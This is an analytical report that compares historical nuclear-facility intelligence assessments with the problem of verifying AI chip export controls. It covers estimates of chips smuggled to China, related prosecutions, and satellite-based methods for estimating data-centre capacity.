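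In the 1980s inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear site at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place. American agencies suspected that Iraq also wanted a bomb, but they badly underestimated its progress and missed a large project to enrich uranium with electromagnets, a method that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Iraq had been working on the project for most of a decade when inspectors uncovered it in the summer of 1991. By then Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War had given them wider access, and a defector had described the equipment.

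Analysts didn't want to underestimate Iraq again. In 2001 they learned that it was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes abroad. The CIA believed the tubes were for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. The US Energy Department, which had the government's leading centrifuge experts, thought they were more likely for conventional rockets. Leading to War, a website that collects statements from the period, quotes one of the department's reasons: the tubes had an anodised coating, which would protect them in outdoor storage but could react badly with uranium gas.

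In October 2002 the agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and could assemble a device by the end of the decade. A presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman reviewed the estimate in *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report. The commission found that the nuclear judgement "hinged chiefly" on the tubes, according to the text reproduced in OnTheIssues' *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs* (2005). The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both the claim that the tubes were for centrifuges and the conclusion that the programme had restarted. The Energy Department rejected the claim about the tubes but accepted the conclusion, even though rejecting the claim left it without the main evidence.

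Other clues about the tubes were weaker than they looked. One report said Saddam Hussein had taken a personal interest in them. Senate investigators later pointed out that his interest might show the tubes were a high priority, but not that they were for a nuclear program. The secrecy of the purchases was also weak evidence. UN sanctions barred Iraq from importing conventional arms as well as nuclear equipment, so it had reason to hide an order of rocket parts too.

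IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and reported in March 2003 that they had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything except rockets. The United States and its allies invaded about two weeks later. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. It also judged that the tubes were for rockets. The Robb-Silberman commission said the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's suspected weapons programmes, as the Arms Control Association reported. Establishing what the tubes were for took about two years if one accepts the IAEA's finding, and more than three if one relies on the Survey Group's.

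### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production at Yongbyon in return for economic and diplomatic concessions. In August 1998, American officials leaked that satellites had found a large underground project at nearby Kumchang-ri. About 15,000 people were working there, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998), and intelligence analysts believed the workers were building either a reactor or a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. The analysts expected construction to take two to six years. The Defense Intelligence Agency was adamant that the site was a nuclear weapons facility, but senior officials had not reached a conclusion.

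FAS's *Kumchangni* lists other grounds for suspicion from South Korean reports, including troops around the area, high-voltage wire and an artificial lake. Troops guard many things besides reactors, though, and the planned cavern, at 400,000 cubic metres, could hold either a 200-megawatt reactor or an arms depot. An opposition politician in Seoul went much further and predicted that North Korea would soon make enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

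According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, North Korea said the site was for storing food and asked for $300 million to let Americans see it. The two sides eventually agreed on food assistance instead of cash. One American sceptic, Quinones, a former State Department desk officer for North Korea, argued in *North Korea's Underground Construction* (1998) that members of the intelligence community had leaked the story to influence policy.

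A team of 14 Americans visited the site in May 1999. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reproduces the State Department's account. The team measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex, crossing them several times by routes it chose. Most tunnels were bare rock, and the team found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The department also concluded that the tunnels were the wrong size and layout for a reactor of the Yongbyon type and not well designed for reprocessing. This finding was more convincing than the lack of equipment, because North Korea could have removed machines in the nine months after the leak but could hardly have changed the tunnels' size and layout. The U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reports that a second team found the complex still empty in May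 2000.

The main question took ten months to answer, the fastest of the four cases, but the visits didn't establish what the tunnels were for. When asked what the North Koreans had said about the tunnels' purpose, the U.S. State Department's spokesman replied that his government focused on facts on the ground, not on what North Korea said things were for. The department also said that the site could support a nuclear facility after substantial modifications. The visits also couldn't show what North Korea was doing elsewhere. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a uranium enrichment plant that it had secretly built at Yongbyon.

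### The reactor at Al Kibar

On 6 September 2007, Israeli jets destroyed a building near Al Kibar, in the Syrian desert. The following April, American officials said they thought it was a covert nuclear reactor. The transcript, *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria’s Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), describes how they reached that conclusion.

They had traced contacts between Syrian officials and North Korean nuclear specialists back to about 1997. By 2003 they judged from who was involved that the contacts were probably about nuclear work, but they didn't know what the project was or where. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in eastern Syria. A search of satellite images then turned up a large building near the Euphrates. Its exterior was already complete and revealed little, with no massive electricity supply, ventilation or cooling system visible. The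 officials said the Syrians had added thin walls and a false roof to hide a shape much like that of the reactor building at Yongbyon.

In the spring of 2007 the Americans obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, many of them inside the building during construction. They showed a steel-lined concrete vessel and rows of vertical tubes for fuel and control rods, similar to those at Yongbyon. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts to the satellite images to make sure it was the same building. The officials wouldn't say who had supplied the photographs.

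The analysts had also considered other explanations. A reactor for generating electricity would have needed power lines, and there were none. Syria already had facilities better suited to research. The site lacked the turbines and fuel storage of an oil-fired power station, and had no pipes for irrigation or water treatment. The analysts also concluded that Syria probably wasn't hosting the reactor for North Korea. Syria denied that the building was nuclear.

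The officials gave a separate level of confidence for each claim:

| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| North Korea and Syria had cooperated on nuclear matters for a decade | High |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium at the time of the strike, higher later |
| The plutonium was for a weapons programme | Low |

The last line puzzled reporters. The officials explained that they believed the reactor was for weapons because they saw no other logical use for it, but that they had little direct evidence. They had found no weapons programme, and no reprocessing plant near the site. One of them agreed that the project made "no sense" without reprocessing. So they thought the claim was probable but had low confidence in it, a combination that is easy to misread. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued the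 same day, said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. That sentence alone doesn't show how little direct evidence the officials had.

By the time IAEA inspectors arrived in June 2008, Syria had demolished what was left of the building, buried the remains and put up a new building on top. The inspectors still found particles of chemically processed uranium, which Syria said came from the Israeli bombs, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*. Syria had also tried to buy pumps and large quantities of graphite and barite, a mineral that can be used in radiation shielding. It said these were for civilian, non-nuclear use, but the IAEA (2010) judged that they could also help in building a reactor. A resolution of the agency's board, IAEA (2011), recorded the conclusion that the building was "very likely" a reactor.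 Syria refused to cooperate further, and the case stayed open until after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

In July 2026 the new government told the IAEA about another undeclared site. Inspectors had to tear down walls there to reach about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, according to Liechtenstein (2026), in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that fuel rods made up 55 tonnes of it. Excavation at Al Kibar had exposed cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. The IAEA confirmed that Syria had been building one and had made fuel for it. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, called the reactor "almost completed" and very efficient at producing material for weapons, but said the old government's intentions "cannot be judged", according to Murphy (2026), in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful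 for weapons, IAEA chief says*.

Inspectors also visited a site for planned reprocessing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past secret nuclear* (2026). If this is right, the case for a weapons purpose is considerably stronger, because Syria was planning the step whose absence had troubled everyone at the 2008 briefing. The IAEA's board closed the investigation on 9 September 2026, 19 years after the strike, without an official finding on the facility's purpose.

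### What went wrong, and in which direction

Iraq appears twice in this comparison because the agencies made opposite errors there.

| Case | What observers got right | What they got wrong or never learned | What answered the main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk | Treaty breach | Some took early warning for missile defence | Soviet admission |
| Iraq before 1991 | Interest in a bomb | Missed the scale and the main method | Defector, and inspections after defeat |
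| Iraq in 2002 | Large purchases of tubes | Tubes were for rockets, and the programme had ended | Inspections, then a search after the invasion |
| Kumchang-ri | Large tunnel complex | No reactor or reprocessing plant; purpose unknown | Visits agreed with North Korea |
| Al Kibar | Reactor | Purpose still officially open | Interior photographs, then access after Assad's fall |

The observers did best on claims they could check against something physical, such as the direction of an antenna or the tubes in a reactor vessel. They did worse when they had to infer a whole weapons programme from a purchase or a hole in the ground. In three of the cases, the question about the facility's purpose arose from satellite imagery, but in every case the answer depended on someone who had been inside or on an admission by the state concerned.

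Deception indicated wrongdoing more reliably than it indicated purpose. The Soviet Union lied about a radar that broke a treaty, but the radar was for early warning and had been put on that site because it was cheaper. Iraq bought tubes covertly, but they were for rockets. Syria hid a reactor that it was legally required to declare, whatever its purpose. American officials said in 2008 that the cover-up was "inconsistent with peaceful nuclear intentions", but a government that had built any undeclared reactor would have had a reason to destroy the evidence.

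Each failure also influenced the next assessment. The shock of 1991 made analysts more willing to believe the worst about Iraq in 2002. By 2008 the intelligence officials carefully separated evidence from assessment, which one of them called a lesson from previous experience. This made their claims about Syria more precise, but the reporters wondered why anyone would bomb a reactor on a low-confidence judgement.

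An error rate calculated from these cases would be misleading. They are famous because somebody noticed a facility, argued about it in public and eventually got some kind of answer. They leave out suspicions that analysts dropped after a week and secret facilities that nobody has found. Governments also choose which evidence to release and when. Officials at the 2008 briefing, for example, said they hoped disclosure would strengthen the American position in talks with North Korea.

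### How far the comparison reaches AI chips

The aluminium tubes are the closest match to AI chips. They were mass-produced goods that could have gone into centrifuges or conventional rockets, and Iraq had to hide the purchase in either case. Buyers of diverted AI chips also have to hide the purchase, whatever they want the chips for. But the Energy Department's experts could examine a tube's coating to see whether it suited a centrifuge, whereas a B200 is identical whether it is meant for a weapons laboratory or a shopping assistant.

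Data center buildings also reveal less about their purpose than nuclear facilities do. A plutonium reactor needs a vessel, fuel channels and heavy shielding, so the Americans could rule one out at Kumchang-ri by measuring the tunnels. A data hall with enough power and cooling suits almost any computation. It also keeps no trace of past work comparable to the uranium particles at Al Kibar, which survived an air strike, demolition and burial. If the operator removes the servers, an inspector finds cables and pipes that another tenant could use equally well.

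The speed of conversion matters even more. Analysts expected the supposed plant at Kumchang-ri to take years to finish, so a second visit after twelve months was still useful. A data centre operator can change the workload in minutes, so an inspector who sees the chips running a weather model in the morning learns almost nothing about what they will run that afternoon.

Base rates also differ greatly. Few states build a plutonium reactor in secret and without power lines, and those that do probably want a bomb. Suppose the prior probability of a weapons purpose is 80% for such a reactor and 2% for a large data centre, and an analyst finds a sign of concealment with a likelihood ratio of 3 at each. The probability rises to 92% for the reactor but only to about 6% for the data centre. These figures are invented, but most AI chips are in civilian hands, so an analyst who is as suspicious of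 data centres as of secret reactors will accuse many ordinary businesses.

The ABM Treaty's limits on early-warning radars were easier to verify than current chip rules because they depended on location and orientation, which satellites could photograph. The US remote access rule, for example, depends on who rents the chips and where the tenant's ultimate parent has its headquarters, which satellite images don't show.

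In other ways, chips are easier to investigate than a secret reactor. A few companies design nearly all of them and keep sales records. A large cluster draws a lot of power whenever it runs, while the unfinished reactor at Al Kibar had no visible power supply. Computers can also log their own work, and an inspector with good reason to trust the logs can use them to learn what the chips were doing months before the visit.

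## Sales, shipments and missing chips

Because a few companies design nearly all AI chips, analysts can try to account for the chips by estimating total production and subtracting those they can trace to an owner or a building. The remainder is the number of chips unaccounted for. This calculation is usually more informative for one country's imports or one company's purchases than for the world as a whole.

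### The world's chips as a balance

Koopmanschap and Barten reported Epoch AI's worldwide figures in July 2026:

| | Frontier AI chips |
|---|---|
| Worldwide total | 20.2 million |
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 million |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 million |
| Other owners, some small and some unknown | 3.36 million |
| In facilities that Epoch has identified (also counted above) | about 3 million |

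About 4.5 million chips, or 22% of the total, have no identified owner, and about 17 million have no identified building. Owners are much easier to find because a large cloud company tells its shareholders roughly what it spends on chips, but has no reason to tell them which buildings received the chips. At least 12.7 million chips have a known owner but no identified building.

Most of the chips outside Epoch's catalogue of large sites are presumably in ordinary companies' data centres, so an unlocated chip is not necessarily a hidden one. Some are on ships or in warehouses, like the H200s held up in Hong Kong. Others have failed, and their owners have thrown them away. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner, so some could be in hidden facilities.

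The remainder is also a difference between two large estimates, so a small error in either one changes it a lot. Nvidia publishes its revenue but not the number of chips it sells. If the total of 20.2 million is 5% too high, the remainder by owner falls from 4.5 million to 3.5 million. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that its category "Other" wrongly included the equivalent of about a million H100s, because it had failed to subtract the Nvidia chips belonging to the cloud company Oracle.

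The totals also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI calculated in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026.

### Estimates of chips diverted to China

A worldwide balance can't detect smuggling, because the likely number of smuggled chips is smaller than the errors in the balance. Researchers instead start from known smuggling cases and try to estimate how many others they have missed.

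The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Its report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), models two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries. In the other, real cloud companies buy large numbers directly from server makers and send some on to China. Nobody knows how many such companies exist or how much they order, so the researchers ran the model many times with different plausible values. The results ranged from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.

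The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stock figures implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable. Dealers can advertise chips they don't have, and several dealers can advertise the same chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and measures computing power in H100-equivalents, so a B200 counts as more than one H100. It estimates the total in two ways. The diversion estimate starts from a list of alleged cases, discounts those that may be false, and scales up to account for undetected smuggling. The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year.

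| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch, diversion | To end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch, resale | To end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch gives a 90% chance that the true number lies within each of its ranges. Smuggled chips would provide about a third of China's AI computing power at the combined median and most of it at the top of the range. These estimates exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

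Most of the uncertainty in Epoch's diversion estimate comes from the detection rate, the share of smuggling that investigators and reporters have noticed. The allegations on Epoch's list add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If half of these, or 141,000, reached China and 80% of all smuggling has come to light, the true total is about 176,000. The total is 564,000 at a detection rate of 25% and 1.4 million at 10%. These results are close to the bottom, middle and top of Epoch's range. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch based its median of 25% partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud.

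About 90% of the list of allegations comes from two cases, the prosecution of people linked to the server maker Super Micro and the case against Megaspeed. The Megaspeed case rests on a gap between the number of chips the company imported and the number Nvidia counted at its sites. Epoch allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

Epoch's resale model assumed between 38 and 150 dealers for 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Both numbers are so uncertain that their product has a very wide range. Averaging the resale and diversion estimates narrows the range, but this is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent. Five of the reported cases appear in both estimates, and the resale model relies heavily on CNAS. The newsletter ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents also starts from the CNAS figure for 2024. The three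 estimates agree fairly well, partly because they share inputs.

Customs records can point to smuggling even when no smuggler is caught. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, which would be roughly 100,000 chips at $30,000 each. A smuggler has a reason to lie to Malaysian customs but much less reason to lie to Chinese customs, since Chinese law doesn't forbid the resale of these chips.

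Such a gap can have innocent causes. China counts imports by the country where the goods were made, so a server assembled in Malaysia and sold through a dealer in Hong Kong can appear in Chinese statistics as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysian statistics as an export to Hong Kong. The "servers" category also includes machines without restricted chips. It would help to know how big the gap was before the export controls began, and how big it is for electronics the controls don't cover.

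Nvidia long played down smuggling. In November 2025 a company spokesman called smuggling data-centre systems "extremely difficult and risky", according to Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. In October 2026, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, Nvidia argued that Chinese buyers no longer need its smuggled hardware because Huawei's chips have improved. But unnamed US officials believed that smugglers had already brought in more than 115,000 restricted chips, the number that data centres under construction in western China could hold.

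On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He placed the smuggling far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). He said he first suspected diversion around 2025 (International Business Times UK, *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*).

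Huang's admission establishes that smuggling happens, but it gives no basis for choosing between 290,000 and 1.6 million. If the chips are smuggled three sales after Nvidia's own, Nvidia's records would show only a legal sale to the first customer. According to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*, Senator Elizabeth Warren reminded Huang of his earlier claims that Nvidia tracked every chip.

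### Buyers with nowhere to put their servers

Accounting works better for a single buyer. The capacity test compares the servers a company has bought with the power and floor space available to run them. If it has bought far more than it could run, the surplus must be somewhere else.

The best-known example is OBON, a company in Bangkok. In the Super Micro case, US prosecutors allege that an unnamed Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that smugglers took many of them to China. Bloomberg's sources said this company was OBON. US authorities had not publicly accused OBON of wrongdoing, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). Reuters could not immediately reach OBON for comment.

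Engadget reported that running these servers would have taken about 100 MW, and that officials think Nvidia should have noticed that OBON didn't have that capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought around 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. At 1 to 1.3 kW per chip, they would need 80 to 104 MW, and somewhat more given the B200s' higher draw, so the 100 MW figure is reasonable. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation, so OBON would have needed a large part of the country's capacity, and it's hard to see how the project could have gone unnoticed.

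Nvidia rejected the criticism. A spokesperson said that "a startup's growth plan in a friendly nation" was an opportunity for America and not a red flag. It also argued that a start-up can use its servers to raise money and obtain data-centre space. This argument has some merit, since a young cloud company may well order machines before its building is ready, and lenders accept AI chips as security.

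But the argument explains an order better than a delivery. AI servers lose value quickly, so an honest start-up has a strong reason to delay delivery until it can plug them in. Suppose one in ten honest start-ups would take delivery of this many servers without the power to run them, compared with seven in ten front companies. The likelihood ratio is then 7, which would raise a 5% probability that the buyer is a front company to 27%. That justifies asking where the servers are before shipping any more, but it is far too low to accuse anyone.

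For this test, an analyst has to include space that the buyer rents from other companies, and compare the total capacity with the chips that have arrived, not those on order. A buyer that fails could have its servers in a warehouse or have sold them legally to someone else. A careful smuggler can also pass. In the second route CNAS modelled, the front company is a real cloud business with a real data centre, and it re-exports only some of its chips.

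Some critics apply the test to all of Southeast Asia. Daniel Remler, formerly the head of AI policy at the State Department, told Bloomberg that he had never had a straight answer about how so many chips could be going there if they weren't serving customers in China. The chips may well be serving customers in China, but those customers could be renting them, which would involve no smuggling. Demand is therefore a poor guide to diversion for a whole region, and it remains more useful to compare imported chips with the power available to run them.

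### What the prosecutions establish

The Justice Department has brought roughly six chip-smuggling cases, according to GZERO Media. Court papers are the most detailed evidence available about how the trade works, but they include both what defendants have admitted and what prosecutors only allege.

In the case that the U.S. Department of Justice calls Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* values the H100s and H200s that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at $160 million or more. Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Epoch lists the shipment as 1,776 H100s,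 about 0.25% of its median estimate for all smuggling.

The department also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who are presumed innocent. The allegation that smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels is from the complaint against Gong and concerns different chips from Hsu's, although GZERO Media combines the two.

Prosecutors traced more than $50 million in payments to Hsu and his company back to China. They listed the chips' destinations as mainland China, Hong Kong and other places. The Justice Department did not specify the final use, saying only that such chips have both civilian and military applications, which is true of every H100. The local headline called them "military grade". The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) points out that, on the day the department announced the case, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. Hsu broke the law, but some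 of his customers may have wanted the chips for work that Washington was about to allow.

The Super Micro case is far larger and mostly unproven. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Department of Justice, March 2026) names the defendants as Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker; Ting-Wei Sun, a broker; and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan. Prosecutors allege that the men had the Southeast Asian company order servers using false documents, sent the servers on to China in unmarked boxes, and deceived inspectors.

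The intermediary's purchases totaled $2.5 billion, according to the department, though news reports often give that figure as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors allege that most of what the intermediary bought went to China, but the only amount they give for diversion is at least $510 million, over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men. Liaw pleaded not guilty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, and Chang is a fugitive. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, because he had little reason to admit to a scheme that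 didn't exist, but it doesn't prove the case against Liaw or establish the full amount.

Prosecutors say the servers went to customers in China but have not named those customers. Bloomberg's sources said one was Alibaba. Alibaba denied any business ties with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers in the indictment, and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. If the sources are right, the most likely use of the servers is Alibaba's ordinary business of cloud services and AI models.

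### Profit or state direction

Smuggling chips can be very profitable. Epoch AI puts resale prices in China at up to twice what the manufacturer charges, and one reported batch worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. CNAS calculated that the smugglers in three reported cases probably made about $140 million, more than double BIS's annual budget for enforcing export controls. An Nvidia spokesperson called smuggling "a losing proposition", according to Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China*, but that seems true mainly for smugglers who get caught. With margins this large, people would smuggle chips even if the Chinese government took no interest.

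A programme run by the state should leave a different pattern in the records:

| Record | Smuggling for profit | State direction |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | High markups that fall when legal supply improves | Purchases continue even when the price makes no commercial sense |
| Orders | Many dealers, many sizes of order | A few large orders, matched to planned sites |
| Payments | Deposits from many unrelated customers | Different intermediaries paid from one state budget |
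| Deliveries | Whoever pays | Selected institutes or sites first |

Most known cases resemble the middle column. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and one dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Grey-market demand seemed to fall in July 2025, when the US government again allowed sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

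This evidence is biased toward dealers, because they have to advertise and reporters can find them. A ministry that arranged its own purchases would not need to advertise, so its orders would be missing from all of these sources. The evidence shows that much of the trade is commercial, but it can't rule out a separate state channel. The government could also tolerate the dealers and benefit from the chips without directing anyone, and the trade records would look the same as if it had no policy.

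The clearest allegation of a state buyer comes from the case against Greg Lui, a Californian computer dealer whom US authorities arrested in October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million in hardware and selling servers to the Chinese government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). The newspaper could not reach him for comment. Documents in the indictment trace one shipment unusually well. A purchase order covers 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, and a packing list shows them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged accomplice then emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China.

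Even if prosecutors prove all of this, a sale to the government would not show that the government ran the smuggling operation. "The Chinese government" could mean a military laboratory or a city's computing centre. Public bodies in China buy restricted chips fairly openly. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that studies illicit trade, found that universities and research institutes procured at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Lui allegedly acted for profit, and a dealer with that motive has little reason to ask what the customer plans to run on the chips.

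## Satellite images, power and heat

Trade records can show that servers crossed a border but seldom where they were installed, so analysts also look for data centres in satellite images. An image can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much heat its cooling equipment can remove, which lets analysts estimate how many chips the building could hold. It seldom shows who controls the chips or what they compute.

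### From an image to a chip count

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group estimates the size of the sites in its public catalogue. Its researchers usually start with a news report, a permit or a company statement. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked there for cleared land and compared the new buildings with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Warehouses can be just as large, so the researchers look for a combination of cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

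The cooling equipment is the most useful, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its size and the number and width of its fans. Counting the fans takes an image in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. Two formulas then lead from heat to chips:

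IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment uses. The cooling overhead is slightly above 1 because the cooling system also removes heat from lights and power supplies.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives the towers a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document lists a water flow that converts to about 212 MW, so this step was accurate to within about 1%. Product specifications suggest that such estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, although Epoch has not seen errors that large when it identified the equipment correctly. When Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft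 site in Wisconsin, the model gave 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

With a cooling overhead between 1 and 1.2, the first formula gives the Omaha building 175 to 210 MW of IT power. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the catalogue entry for the site, puts each building at only 79 MW. Google may have installed spare towers or sized them for the hottest days of the year. Cooling equipment shows how much heat a building can remove, which can be much more than its computers produce.

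Even if 79 MW is right, the number of chips depends on their type. If each H100 needs about 1.3 kW, plus the 14% that Epoch adds for other computing equipment, the building could run about 53,000 of them. Epoch thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which gives a range of 38,000 to 75,000 H100s. Google uses TPUs rather than H100s, and Epoch infers the TPU generation from the date each building opened.

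| What 79 MW could run | Computing power in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 53,000 H100s | 53,000 |
| 38,000 B200s in racks of 72 | 86,000 |
| Google's TPUs, building opened in April 2024 | 40,000 |
| Google's TPUs, building opened around June 2026 | 111,000 |

The last two rows are Epoch's estimates for two real buildings with the same power. The newer building has almost three times the computing capacity, so a wrong guess about the chips can matter more than a typical error in the power estimate.

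Other documents can narrow the range. Epoch AI has six estimates of total power for each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Some come from direct reports and others from its own models. The estimates run from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

### Signs that a site is running

A finished building may still be empty, so for *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI looked for movement at a campus in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. Satellite cameras can record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured fringes in the image. One building's fans showed these fringes in June 2025, and in March 2026 water vapour seemed to be rising from its cooling towers. A second building had no vapour and still had a crane over it, so Epoch didn't yet count it as fully operational.

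By August 2026 three buildings were running, with an estimated 170 MW of IT power and computing power equal to 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts this at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate assumes that the halls contain Huawei's Ascend chips. If they contained B200s, the same power would support more than twice as much computing. Satellite images can't show how many racks are empty, so Epoch also adjusts for this using a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the district.

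Thermal cameras might make it easier to tell whether a site is running. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can record heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres. That could be fine enough to show warm roofs, chillers and substations, but researchers have not yet established how well thermal imaging works for data centres.

Epoch's catalogue grew from 13 American sites in November 2025 to 86 sites by September 2026. In early December Epoch estimated that the catalogue included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% chance that the true share was between 30% and 79%. The 15% figure from July was a share of chips and came from an earlier version of the catalogue.

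Better coverage doesn't necessarily reveal who is using a site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has 221 MW of IT power, but says only that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips. Confidential rental contracts cause the same problem in the United States.

### Checking what companies say

Satellite images are particularly good for checking claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites with what companies and public bodies had said about them.

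Khazna Data Centers announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A free image taken the day before by the European Sentinel-2 satellite supports this. Each pixel is ten metres across, but the image shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth.

On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. But images from May and June show foundation work still under way, and what look like steel supports were only nearing completion in August. An image from 3 April also shows unfinished foundations, though it is weak evidence by itself because it was taken 18 days before the announcement. The federation considers the statement inaccurate but acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

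Khazna also postponed the opening, first saying that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025 and then giving December 2026 for the initial phase. The first schedule was ambitious, since data centres usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening. Builders often miss deadlines, and the Ajman images are evidence of optimistic publicity rather than a concealed purpose.

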